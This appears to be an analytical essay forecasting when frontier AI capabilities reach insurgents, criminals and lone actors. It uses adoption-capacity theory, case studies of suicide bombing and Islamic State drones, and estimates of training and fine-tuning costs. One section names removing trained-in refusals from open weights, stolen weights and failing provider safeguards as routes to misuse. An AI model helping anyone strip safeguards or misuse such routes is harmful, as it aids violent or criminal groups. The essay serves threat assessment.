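# Which advanced AI capabilities will reach non-state actors, and how quickly

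## The theory of how military innovations spread, and how AI models are obtained

AI capabilities spread to non-state actors when abilities that first appeared in the most advanced AI systems become available to armed, terrorist or criminal groups, or to individuals, acting outside the control of a government. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date frontier models, and only a few companies build them. Some of their abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or explaining a laboratory procedure to someone without the training for it, would be useful to an insurgent army or a fraud ring. A useful forecast specifies the capability, the kind of group and the date, so that governments can try to delay the spread where possible and otherwise prepare defenses.

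Political scientists studied how other technologies spread long before language models existed. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010), of the University of Pennsylvania, argued that to adopt a military innovation, a state or group needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. He calls this adoption-capacity theory, and it covers both navies and terrorist groups.

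### Money and organization

Horowitz uses "innovation" to mean a change in how an organization fights, and new hardware is usually only part of that change. He recounts an example in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its officers, who were the best in the world at fighting with battleships, at first used it to launch planes that spotted targets for those battleships. The innovation came from American and Japanese officers, who used the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed war at sea.

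Diffusion begins at what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when a first user's action makes the innovation's full potential reasonably clear to others. For nuclear weapons this was the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Horowitz's work. Other states then try to adopt or counter the innovation, or they rearrange their alliances. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, with a few risk-takers first, then a rush, then stragglers.

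Financial intensity depends on how much an innovation costs to acquire and use, and on whether civilian markets already supply its parts. The price of each unit of hardware matters most. Civilian demand also matters because it attracts more producers and investment. In the nineteenth century, profits from fast freight helped to build dense railroad networks around the world, and armies found it hard to keep a lasting advantage in moving troops by rail. Stealth technology, by contrast, has no civilian buyers and is expensive and complex to build, and other countries have found it unusually hard to copy.

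Organizational capital is a group's ability to change its recruitment, training, structure and routines to use something new. It is much harder to observe than money, so Horowitz relies on three indicators. One is the organization's focus on a critical task, meaning how it understands its job. An organization that defines its job by a goal can adopt new ways of reaching it. If its members have come to equate the goal with one method, they will resist anything that makes that method less important. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz gives the example of the US Army in Vietnam, whose commitment to overwhelming firepower led it to measure success in body counts and made counterinsurgency harder to learn.

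Spending on experimentation is another indicator, since an organization that regularly tries unfamiliar methods has practice in changing. The last indicator is age, because older organizations tend to have more levels of decision-making and more people whose standing rests on expertise in the established methods, so a proposal for change can be blocked at more points.

An analyst can find evidence on all three for national militaries. According to the Yale Review, Horowitz uses internal documents to identify a military's critical task and budgets to gauge its commitment to experiment. He counts its age from the last change of regime or the last major war that the state lost, presumably because such shocks break up old hierarchies. He judges how much organizational capital an innovation demands by how much its first user had.

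This risks circular reasoning, as the Yale reviewer complains, because an analyst who sees a military succeed with an innovation can always conclude that it must have had the organizational capital. Horowitz's answer is to measure capacity just before the innovation appears. That works where good records survive from the earlier date, but they seldom do for clandestine groups.

### What the theory predicts

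Innovations spread more slowly when they are expensive or require an organization to change how it works. High cost favors rich adopters, but the need to reorganize favors flexible ones, which are often neither rich nor well established. Having to reorganize also lengthens the first user's lead, because rivals can't simply buy new ways of working.

An innovation that is expensive and requires major organizational change should therefore spread slowly and to very few actors. Most states will ally themselves with an adopter or look for a cheaper way to counter the innovation. If an innovation is expensive but requires little organizational change, rich states can get it more or less when they decide to pay for it, while poorer states wait for the price to fall. This reinforces the existing ranking of powers. An innovation that is cheap but requires major organizational change is awkward for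 established powers, because nearly everyone can afford it and the actors that adopt it are the ones with the least to unlearn. An innovation that is cheap and fits existing routines should spread fastest and furthest, and its first users should lose their advantage soonest.

Horowitz tested the theory on four cases. The placements below follow the Yale Review, and the outcomes also draw on another review of the book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

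| Innovation | Financial intensity | Organizational capital required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies mastered it; most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Major powers pulled further ahead; falling costs later let in new adopters |
| Battlefleet warfare | Medium | Medium | Newer naval powers such as Germany gained on Britain after the dreadnought, an all-big-gun battleship, made older fleets obsolete |
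| Suicide terrorism | Low | High | Young groups adopted it; several successful older groups did not |

Many uses of AI are likely to be low on both scales. For example, a gang that already sends fraudulent messages spends little and reorganizes nothing when it starts drafting them with a chatbot. The theory predicts rapid and wide adoption for such uses, but the book's four cases do not test this prediction because none of them is low on both scales.

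The nuclear case shows that these placements can change. As technical information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience, the cost of a weapons program fell, and states that could not have managed one in 1950 became able to. A state could also spread the expense over many years and still end up with a powerful weapon. The cost of an AI capability can also fall, so any rating of one as expensive needs a date.

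Critics have pointed out that the theory explains who can adopt an innovation much better than it explains who wants to. The Yale reviewer cites North Korea, which built nuclear weapons with one of the poorest economies in the world because its rulers wanted them badly enough. The same reviewer objects that Horowitz treats adoption as all or nothing, so France's smaller aircraft carriers count as a failure to adopt carrier warfare when they look more like a partial success. Both objections matter more for armed groups than for navies, because a militia may get a good deal of use from a crude version of a technology, and many groups will have no interest in a capability they could easily acquire.

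### From navies to armed groups

Horowitz extended the theory to terrorist groups by treating suicide bombing as a military innovation. The tactic cost almost nothing (he cites an estimate of $150 for a bomb), but its organizational demands were far greater. A group had to recruit differently, drop the usual training in escape and interrogation, persuade people to accept certain death, and lose members who might have been useful for years. Hezbollah, which began its campaign in Lebanon in 1982, was a new organization with no settled way of operating. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA all had long records of successful violence by other means, and none of them adopted suicide bombing in the short or medium term.

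Horowitz's indicators were harder to apply to terrorist groups, which rarely have a research budget that anyone can inspect. Evidence of how they see their critical task is also patchy, so he used their age instead. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity and the Spread of Suicide Bombing"*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) argue that size is a better gauge of flexibility, and that his statistics can't separate groups that couldn't adopt suicide bombing from groups that didn't want to. They still accept that organizational obstacles slow the spread of military innovations in general.

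The suicide bombing case also involves tacit knowledge, which neither scale captures well. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in words. In the mid-1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, and Osama bin Laden wanted a major attack. He still sent commanders to learn such skills from Hezbollah, despite the deep theological differences between the two groups, and they used what they learned in the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in East Africa. Horowitz distinguishes this direct diffusion, in which one group trains another, from indirect diffusion, in which a group copies what it has heard about. Hamas did both. Its members trained with Hezbollah after Israel expelled them to Lebanon in 1992, and reports of the Tamil Tigers' suicide vest in Sri Lanka inspired its later tactics.

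AI could in principle provide some of what such visits provided, by answering questions that a manual leaves open. How much practical skill a model can convey through text is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between writing software and doing laboratory work.

### What Horowitz wrote about AI

When Horowitz wrote about AI in 2018, the leading examples were narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. He classed AI as an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile, and asked where militarily useful AI would come from.

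He expected AI to spread quickly if commercial firms led its development and armed forces needed roughly what those firms were making. Companies would sell it abroad, and competitors in other countries would copy it. Researchers were already publishing their methods, and Google had released TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems, to the public in 2015. But the most valuable military uses might have no civilian counterpart. His main example was software that coordinates an entire battle at machine speed. Military laboratories would develop such systems in secret, and other countries would have to steal them or work out the principles for themselves. Even software with civilian roots might need hardening against hacking and deception before anyone could trust it in combat.

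Horowitz's 2018 article also singled out the cost of computing. Training an advanced system took a great deal of hardware, far more than running it. If training remained too expensive for companies in most countries, he reasoned, AI would spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage.

General-purpose AI models have followed the commercial path. Companies develop them for office work, programming and conversation, and sell access around the world. Only a few large companies and states can train a frontier model, but a very large number of organizations can use one. AI therefore combines two conditions that Horowitz had weighed as alternatives. Its financial intensity depends on whether a group has to build its own model, which has something like the cost structure of a warship program, or can use someone else's for something closer to a monthly bill.

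In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Horowitz expected most military uses of AI to derive from commercial systems and to spread without giving anyone a long lead. He argued that merely knowing a rival had built a system for some task would help others build one, and that those who could not train a system could have hackers steal it. He thought that controlling the spread would be relatively difficult. He also argued that applications differ in how much organizational change they demand. Software that helps analysts recognize a missile launch fits into an existing job, whereas replacing a few expensive piloted aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would radically change how an air force works. This is his most useful point for forecasting, because it means that the organizational rating should apply to a particular use of AI by a particular group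 rather than to AI as a whole.

These writings concern competition between states. Judging by its title, so does his article on AI and strategic stability, which prompted the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). His conclusions can't be applied unchanged to small groups, because a state that is slow to reorganize may still have a domestic AI industry to draw on, while a militia has only what it can buy, download or steal.

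### Four ways to get a model

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. During training, computers process an enormous quantity of text, images or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output. Running the model means applying the finished weights to a new request. Both steps take computing power, or compute. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, while a single copy of the finished model runs on a small fraction of those chips.

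Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify it, so it matters how the developer releases it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers or a partner's, and customers send requests and receive answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

A non-state group can get at a capability by four routes.

The simplest route is to use a provider's service, which requires an account and a modest payment but no technical staff. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, monitor traffic for signs of misuse and close accounts. These measures are called safeguards. A group can use this route for a given purpose only if the safeguards fail to stop it, and the route can close again when the provider improves them. Providers can also block access bought from a middleman or through somebody else's account.

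When a group downloads open weights and runs the model itself, no company sees its requests, and the developer can't recall the file. A user with some skill can also weaken or remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The group must buy or rent chips and find someone who can keep the system working. It may also train the model a little further on material of its own choosing. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch.

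Stolen weights would give a group the same freedom with a closed model, possibly one more capable than any developer has released openly. Stealing them requires breaking into a well-defended company or getting help from an insider, but the group that uses the model need not be the one that steals it. A foreign intelligence service might steal a model and pass it to a militia it sponsors, or a criminal might sell copies. A model that leaked onto the open internet would be available to everyone, much as if the developer had published it.

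The remaining route is to train a model. No insurgency or gang could plausibly train a frontier model, because it would need to gather the chips, the data and a team of scarce engineers without attracting attention. But hobbyists and students routinely train small models for narrow jobs, such as recognizing one class of object in video, so this route deserves attention wherever the dangerous capability is narrow.

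### Kinds of group

How much any of these routes helps depends on who is trying to use it, and the organizations called "non-state actors" have very little in common.

Insurgencies that hold territory are the non-state actors most like states. They can tax, extort or trade, keep workshops running and let some members specialize. The Tamil Tigers, for example, trained their best recruits separately, then chose suicide attackers from among them. Such groups can afford hardware and assign staff to it. But their commanders are also likely to have established methods and reputations to protect, so Horowitz would expect them to resist new methods.

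Clandestine cells usually have little money and a handful of members, each of whom does several jobs. Secrecy limits them further, because every outside expert they consult and every unusual purchase they make risks discovery. They are small and often new, so they have few hierarchies to overturn. But contact with more experienced groups is one of the main ways armed groups learn, and a cell that avoids contact loses much of that opportunity to learn.

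Criminal businesses range from a few partners to large trafficking organizations. The successful ones have steady revenue and can hire or contract for technical skill much as legitimate firms do. They also learn quickly whether a method makes money. Armed groups' use of drones gives some support for expecting criminal businesses to adopt new technology early. *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, which covers 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019, found that drug-trafficking groups were more likely than others to take up drones. Ties to other groups were the strongest predictor, and sponsorship by Iran was also significant.

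A lone individual has personal savings and no staff. Organizational capital hardly applies, because there is no organization to reform. The limits are the range of skills one person can master and the hours available for a project. An AI model that supplies missing expertise could therefore matter a great deal to someone working alone on tasks that one person can complete at a keyboard, though it does less for tasks that need many people.

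These categories overlap. Some insurgencies run drug businesses, and a lone attacker may have a mentor abroad. An analyst classifying a particular group should use the label only as a first guess, then look at the group's budget, technical staff and contacts.

### From access to arrival

An actor that obtains a model may still be unable to use it, and the historical cases show how long that can last. China's navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades when Horowitz wrote in 2018 that it was only starting to build real competence. The Soviet Union tried for decades to develop carrier operations and failed. Colombia's FARC, an armed group, reportedly attempted suicide bombing and could not make it work.

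A group's adoption of an AI capability can be divided into three events. Access is when the group can first obtain and run a model with the capability. First use is when it first tries the capability in an operation. Routine, effective use begins when the group can repeat the result without exceptional luck or one irreplaceable member, and when the model gives it real uplift, meaning an improvement over what the same people could do without AI. News reports tend to record first use. Defenders deciding how much to spend need the date of routine use, unless the weapon could kill thousands in a single attack, in which case they need the date of first use.

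Two intervals connect these events to the frontier. The access lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. The adoption delay is the time between a group's first access and its routine, effective use. Together with cost, they give a simple forecasting rule:

**arrival date = earliest date on which any route is open and affordable + adoption delay**

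Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability first appears in a closed model in month 0, and that the provider's safeguards block the use in question. An open-weight model matches it in month 12. A criminal business can afford to run that model immediately and needs three months to work it into its operations, so it has the capability in month 15. A clandestine cell can't afford the computing power until month 18 and then needs a year to learn to use the model, so it has the capability in month 30. Now suppose someone steals the closed model's weights and sells them in month 5, at a price the business can afford and the cell can't. The business then has the capability in month 8, but the cell still doesn't have it until month 30.

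The example shows why the rule uses the earliest route. A government that closes three routes but leaves the fourth open may change nothing. A forecast that follows only one route, such as the release of open weights, can give a date that is far too late.

The adoption delay may depend on the route, because running downloaded weights takes technical staff and using a provider's service takes almost none. When it does, the forecaster should add each route's delay to the date that route opens, then take the earliest total. Suppose a group can obtain open weights in month 12 but will need nine months to master them, while a reseller offers unblocked access in month 15 to a closed model that the group can learn to use well within two months. The group would then have the capability by month 17 through the reseller, rather than month 21 through the open weights.

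A group can also get through part of the delay before it has access to a new model. If its members have spent a year working with a weaker model, they will already know how to phrase requests, check the answers and divide the labor, and they may be able to apply those habits to a stronger model within days. But a group that can't make the necessary changes will never gain the capability, however cheap the model becomes.

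The rule gives the date from which a group could use a capability, but some groups will not use it as soon as they can. *Drone Usage by Militant Groups*, a survey of how militants have used drones, found that use depended heavily on the setting of the conflict and the group's aims, as well as on its capacity to adopt them. A forecaster who wants the probability of an attack therefore has to assess the setting and the group's aims separately.

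## What past adoption by armed groups says about the theory

Suicide bombing is a useful test of adoption-capacity theory because nearly any armed group could afford it, so money can't explain why some groups used it and others didn't. Much of the research before Horowitz's 2010 study in *International Organization* looked only at groups that used the tactic. His study also included groups that never used it.

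### Which groups took up suicide bombing

Horowitz started from a database that the RAND Corporation and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism had compiled. It listed 823 terrorist groups from 1968 to July 2006, including some that had announced their existence and then done nothing. He kept only the groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, which left 233. Of these, 41 had used suicide bombing.

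He measured organizational capital by age, which he calculated as 2006 minus the year a group began. The Provisional IRA, which dates from 1969, scores 37, and Hamas, which he dates to 1988, scores 18. He then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the odds of adoption varied with age. The simplest version is:

**log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × age**

Here p is the probability that a group adopted suicide bombing. The estimate of b was −0.066, so a group ten years older had roughly half the odds of adoption. When Horowitz controlled for groups' motives, the conflicts in Lebanon, Israel and Iraq, and links to al-Qaeda, ten additional years of age were associated with about 40 percent lower odds.

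Religious groups accounted for most of this pattern. Horowitz estimated that a religious group up to five years old had a 50 to 60 percent chance of being an adopter. The figure fell to 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at twenty-two. For other groups it stayed below 10 percent at every age, and the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. His explanation is that religious networks passed the necessary know-how from group to group. But 69 of the 75 religious groups in his data were Islamic, so he couldn't tell whether religion in general mattered or only membership in the network where the tactic began.

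Groups with a strong link to al-Qaeda had about six times the odds of adopting the tactic, other things equal. Horowitz also traced individual contacts and found that nearly every adopter up to 2006 had some direct or indirect connection to an earlier one. Hezbollah was the center of this network in the 1980s, and al-Qaeda was from the 1990s. Some groups may have decided to adopt the tactic before looking for a teacher, but Horowitz replies that they would not have needed one unless the tactic involved tacit knowledge. Either way, contact with an experienced group is a sign that a group may adopt the tactic.

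### Why a cheap tactic did not spread to everyone

The Provisional IRA had the money, the explosives and members willing to risk death. Horowitz draws on Brian Jackson's research into the group's own documents, which lists the criteria the group used to judge operations. One was the safety of its members, whom it called volunteers. An attack that requires a volunteer's death does not meet that criterion, however much damage it does.

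The IRA was able to learn in other ways. It reorganized in the 1970s after studying the Palestine Liberation Organization, ETA and West Germany's Baader-Meinhof Gang, and it kept improving the kinds of attack it already knew. Horowitz's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2008) reports that on a few occasions the IRA also took families hostage and forced the husband to drive a bomb to a checkpoint. Horowitz doesn't count these attacks as adoption of suicide attacks, because the drivers were not members and had not volunteered. They suggest that the IRA sometimes wanted the results of a suicide attack but would not ask its own people to carry one out.

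Fatah, the largest faction in the Palestine Liberation Organization, took up suicide bombing only in 2000, years after its younger rivals Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and did so through a new formation, the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade. Fatah's members had earned their standing through hijackings, kidnappings and remote attacks, so a new method threatened the people with the most influence.

Suicide attacks also came to require less reorganization. Hamas and Islamic Jihad at first used trained members and lost their experience when they died. By the early 2000s, the groups were recruiting sympathizers from the community for a single operation and preparing them briefly. *Industrialized Martyrdom* (Goldenberg 2023) describes a wider shift after 2001 towards less skilled attackers and less protected targets, and cites 187 suicide attacks worldwide from 1981 to 2000 and 7,082 from 2001 to 2019. A rating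 of how much reorganization an innovation requires therefore needs a date, as an estimate of its price does.

### The dispute over age

Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalyzed the case and concluded that it does not support the theory. They argued for measuring a group's size instead of its age, starting from Horowitz's own sources. Horowitz had borrowed the idea of disruptive innovation from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who wrote about large firms' trouble with it and gave examples of old firms that coped and young ones that failed. Horowitz had also suggested in a footnote that larger terrorist groups might be slower to adopt, but said the data to test this were lacking. Gilli and Gilli collected some data and sorted groups into four size bands, from under 100 members to over 10,000. If size makes a group rigid, the larger groups should have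 adopted less often, but size made no difference in some of their models, and larger groups adopted more often in others.

They also found a flaw in how Horowitz calculated age. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year scores 23, the same as a group that formed in 1983 and was still fighting in 2006. The score therefore reflects only when a group was founded. It can show that groups from earlier years adopted less often, but not whether groups become less likely to adopt as they get older. This matters because 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some of them may have formed with suicide attacks already in mind, in which case their flexibility doesn't explain why they adopted the tactic.

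Gilli and Gilli's last objection is to Horowitz's assumption that every group had reason to consider the tactic because all of them were fighting for survival. They thought a group would want to use the tactic more when its enemy was hard to hit by ordinary means. They used the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army as a rough measure of this difficulty. Once they included this measure, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

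Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli quote his reply at length. He said that size was irrelevant to his theory and that the theory rests on a broader literature than Christensen's work. He also thought their size bands were too wide, since one of them puts a group of 100 with a group of 1,000. He restated his core prediction that groups founded before 1981 should adopt suicide attacks less often than later groups, because they had built their routines before the tactic existed. He also ran new tests, one of which left out groups that had disappeared before 1987. On armored vehicles, he pointed out that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as bases and police stations, and that some hit buses.

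Horowitz's restatement explains why the measure uses founding dates, but it doesn't solve the problem of groups that formed after September 11. His point about the vehicles is stronger, because they are a poor guide to how well a police station is protected. But there is separate evidence that incentives matter. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, using data on at least 22,000 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2016, found that groups used suicide attacks more often against well-protected targets, and that those attacks succeeded more often there.

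Goldenberg found support for both sides. He counted the suicide attacks each of 140 groups carried out between 1998 and 2012, rather than just recording whether a group had carried out any. Groups carried out more attacks when the state they were fighting fielded more soldiers. Older groups and those that had adopted the tactic late in their existence carried out fewer, so established habits may limit how heavily a group uses a new method even after trying it. Other explanations remain possible, including the argument in Robert Braun and Michael Genkin's *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* that some cultures make the tactic easier to accept.

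The claim that low cost isn't enough for adoption still holds, because 192 of the 233 groups never used a tactic that nearly all of them could afford. The claim that contacts matter also holds, although the direction of causation is uncertain. The claim about age is much weaker. The histories of the IRA and Fatah make it plausible that settled routines hinder adoption, but the statistics can't separate that effect from a change in fashion after 2001. An analyst should look for these routines, such as the criteria by which a group judges success or the skills that earn promotion, and give little weight to the group's founding date.

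### The Islamic State's drones, 2014 to 2017

Small drones are a different kind of test because the theory predicts that they would spread quickly. They were cheap, and they could help an armed group with things it was already doing. The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, left unusually good evidence of how it adopted them.

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler 2018) dates the Islamic State's first known purchases to October 2014. Two Bangladeshi brothers used their technology companies in Britain as cover, and by August 2015 they had ordered drone parts and other equipment from at least nine firms in the United States and Canada. The early orders were probably meant to help the group defend itself against American drones. Across all its known channels, the group bought from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries.

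The Islamic State ran its drone program with a good deal of paperwork. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy examined 21 documents that Iraqi forces had captured in Mosul, all apparently from 2015. Seventeen were equipment lists, purchase requests, receipts or purchase forms, and only two were reports of drone use. Such a small collection may not be typical of the group's records. Still, one form had checklists for before and after each flight, and its boxes for the type of mission included "bombing" at least ten months before one of the group's drone attacks killed anyone.

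The group also had workshops, and it had captured factories, machine tools and explosives along with its territory. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, found a centrally controlled system for making rockets and mortars, with quality inspectors and regular production reports. The drone workshops ranged from small and crude to fairly sophisticated. Some built fixed-wing aircraft, and others adapted ordinary store-bought quadcopters.

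Kurdish forces said the Islamic State had attempted an attack with an explosive drone as early as December 2015. In October 2016, according to International Review's *Islamic State's Armed Drone Program*, two more attempts failed before a third killed two Kurdish fighters and wounded two French soldiers. Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova (2017), in *The Islamic State's Drone Documents*, note that by January 12, 2017, the US military was reporting quadcopters that dropped small munitions on Iraqi troops in Mosul. That spring the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. The head of US Special Operations Command recalled a day early that year when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

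These attacks killed only a little over a dozen people, according to military officials, though they injured many more. One surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was treating at least ten people a day. The campaign then shrank quickly, and observers reported seven sightings of the group's drones in September 2017.

It isn't clear how much of the decline was due to countermeasures. The coalition tried to make all of Mosul a no-fly zone for commercial drones, and the Pentagon was testing lasers and nets. But the Islamic State was also losing Mosul and its workshops there. Measures against its suppliers had a less visible effect. In December 2015 a US strike killed one of the Bangladeshi brothers, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of their associates. The bombing peaked more than a year later. When Conflict Armament Research traced nine of the group's quadcopters,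 it found that the sellers were not the firms the brothers had used, so the group evidently had other sources.

The Islamic State's use of drones fits the theory's prediction for cheap innovations that demand little reorganization. Drones improved methods the group already used by letting it correct its mortar fire and guide suicide drivers through the streets. The case fits less well with the idea that bureaucracy hinders new methods, because the forms and central workshops allowed the group to go from a few experiments to dozens of attacks a month. Horowitz acknowledges that established organizations can be good at improving what they already do. Layers of management may make a group slower to accept an unfamiliar method but quicker to expand one it has accepted, so an analyst should judge the two speeds separately.

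### The adoption curve

Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and his co-authors describe a similar sequence in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, which divides violent groups' adoption of consumer technology into four stages. In early adoption, a group tries the technology and mostly fails. During iteration, companies keep improving the technology for their ordinary customers, and the group benefits from those improvements while making its own adjustments. In the breakthrough stage, the group's success rate rises sharply. In the final stage, called competition, companies and governments respond with countermeasures, and the outcome is uncertain.

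The Islamic State's failed attacks in 2016 belong to the first two stages, the bombing campaign of early 2017 to the third, and the no-fly zones to the fourth. Iteration is the most useful stage for forecasting. A failed attempt should not reassure anyone for long, because a group that fails with today's product may succeed with next year's without learning much itself, if the manufacturer makes the product easier to use. The same could happen with AI models, since their developers also work to make them easier for ordinary customers to use.

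The curve has two weaknesses as a forecasting tool. It gives no durations, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how long a group will spend at any stage. The two case studies that illustrate it also cover only technologies that groups adopted, which leaves out any group that tried something, failed and gave up. In its first year, such a group looks the same from the outside as one on the way to a breakthrough.

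Some analysts have tried to predict adoption from features of the technology itself. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, in CTC Sentinel (2026), discuss two published checklists of features that attract terrorists, which include being cheap, simple, reliable and easy to obtain. Nobody has tested either list against evidence. Glazzard and colleagues think terrorists usually look for new uses of readily available things and seldom experiment at the frontiers of knowledge. If so, it may be better to measure the adoption delay from when a capability reaches an ordinary consumer product than from when a laboratory first demonstrates it.

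### Base rates for a forecast

A base rate is how often, or how quickly, something has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use one as a starting estimate and then adjust it for the case at hand. The history of suicide bombing and drones gives a few rough adoption delays. For suicide bombing, the delays in the table start from the attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, when Horowitz considers the innovation to have matured.

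| Group and innovation | Starting point | First use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Tigers, suicide bombing | October 1983 | 1987 | About 4 years |
| Al-Qaeda, suicide bombing | October 1983 | 1998 | About 15 years, but only a few after bin Laden decided on a major attack |
| Fatah, suicide bombing | October 1983 | 2000 | About 17 years |
| Provisional IRA, suicide bombing | October 1983 | Never | None |
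| Islamic State, armed drones | October 2014, first known purchase | October 2016, first deaths | 2 years |

The two-year figure for drones depends on what counts as the start and the end. The delay is longer if it starts when hobbyists could first buy drones, which was before the first known purchase in October 2014. It falls to 14 months if the attempt that Kurdish forces reported in December 2015 counts as first use. Routine use came about six months after the first deaths, or two and a half years after the first known purchase. This pace is probably near the fast end of the range, because few armed groups have had captured factories and an international purchasing network.

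Analysts should not average these delays, because suicide bombing required major reorganization and drones did not. They should first decide which of the two a particular use of AI resembles. Drafting fraudulent messages with a chatbot is closer to the drone case, and the delay could be much shorter than two years because there is no hardware to buy or modify.

The share of groups that had not adopted suicide bombing by mid-2006 depends heavily on which groups are counted. It was 82 percent among the 233 groups with a real record of violence and 94 percent among all 823 groups in the database, though the larger total includes groups that barely existed. The type of group matters even more. By a rough count from Horowitz's figures, about 40 percent of the religious groups had adopted it, compared with about 6 percent of the others.

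Both percentages also need correcting. The database includes groups that disbanded before 1982 and so could not have copied Hezbollah, which makes non-adoption look more common than it was. Some of the groups that had not adopted by 2006 may also have done so later. *Are Suicide Bombings Really Unique?*, which covers attacks up to 2015, found that more groups were using the tactic in that year than ever before. A fair starting estimate for a cheap innovation that requires major reorganization is that well under half of active groups will adopt it within twenty years. The share should be higher for innovations that are cheap and easy to fit in, but there is no equally good count for them.

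### Why successful cases mislead

Studies of diffusion need to include groups that did not adopt, even though the adopters are the ones that leave evidence. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) criticized Robert Pape, a political scientist who had argued that occupation by democracies causes suicide terrorism, for looking only at cases where suicide attacks took place. Even if all those cases involved an occupation, that would not show that occupation made the attacks more likely, because armed groups in many other occupied populations might never have used them. When Horowitz included groups that had not adopted, nationalist or separatist aims did not significantly predict adoption.

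The same mistake makes adoption look faster than it is. In a hypothetical example, ten groups gain access to a technology at the same time. Three adopt it, after one, two and three years, and the other seven still have not done so after five. An analyst who knows only about the three adopters will conclude that groups typically take two years to adopt the technology, even though most of the ten had not adopted it after five years.

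The distortion is worst when a technology is new, because slow adopters haven't had time to adopt it. Horowitz's list of adopters by year shows only five adoptions before 1990, all within about seven years of Hezbollah's first attack. An analyst writing then could not have observed a delay like Fatah's, and would have concluded that groups either adopt quickly or not at all. The analyst would also have badly underestimated the eventual number of adopters, since about two-thirds of the adoptions on the list came after 2001.

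Attacks with unusual weapons are better remembered than failed efforts to develop them, which can make adoption seem more common than it was. Discussions of chemical terrorism often begin with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Fewer people remember that al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons but, according to CTC Sentinel, has never shown a serious operational capability with them.

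The first groups known to use a new AI capability are therefore a poor guide to how fast the rest will follow. A better method is to list every group that could have obtained the capability by a given date, including those never reported to have used it, and record what share has adopted it after one year, two years and so on. Groups that have not adopted it stay on the list as "not yet" while they remain active. Secret use will still cause some undercounting, particularly among criminals, who have no reason to advertise a method that works.

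## Estimating when a capability becomes affordable

A group can't start adopting an AI capability until it can afford it. The price depends on whether the group has to train a frontier model, fine-tune an existing one, or just run one. The most expensive of these options can cost a million times as much as the cheapest.

### What each cost comes to

AI companies seldom publish what a training run cost them, so outsiders estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations involved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

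**cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed per second × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Their reference chip is Nvidia's H800, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. They assume that it reaches 15 to 35 percent of that speed during the main stage of training and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of that size would cost between about $120 million and $560 million. The true cost per operation may be somewhat higher because Kaplan's count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. In this later stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives scores, and the chips spend more of their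 time below full speed. Poleg uses a different approach in *The price of the frontier* and reaches a similar figure. His chart of the most expensive run to date, which goes up to July 2026, puts the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023.

The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that less than 10 percent went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Staff are another large expense. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy made up 2 to 6 percent of the total.

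The same formula can give a rough price for adapting a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) and each token (a word or fragment of a word). Adapting a model with 32 billion parameters by training it on 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand books, would cost between about $20 and $110 in computing. A larger model, more text and several failed attempts could multiply that by a hundred, to about $10,000 at most. Collecting good examples and finding someone who knows how to use them would probably cost more than the computing.

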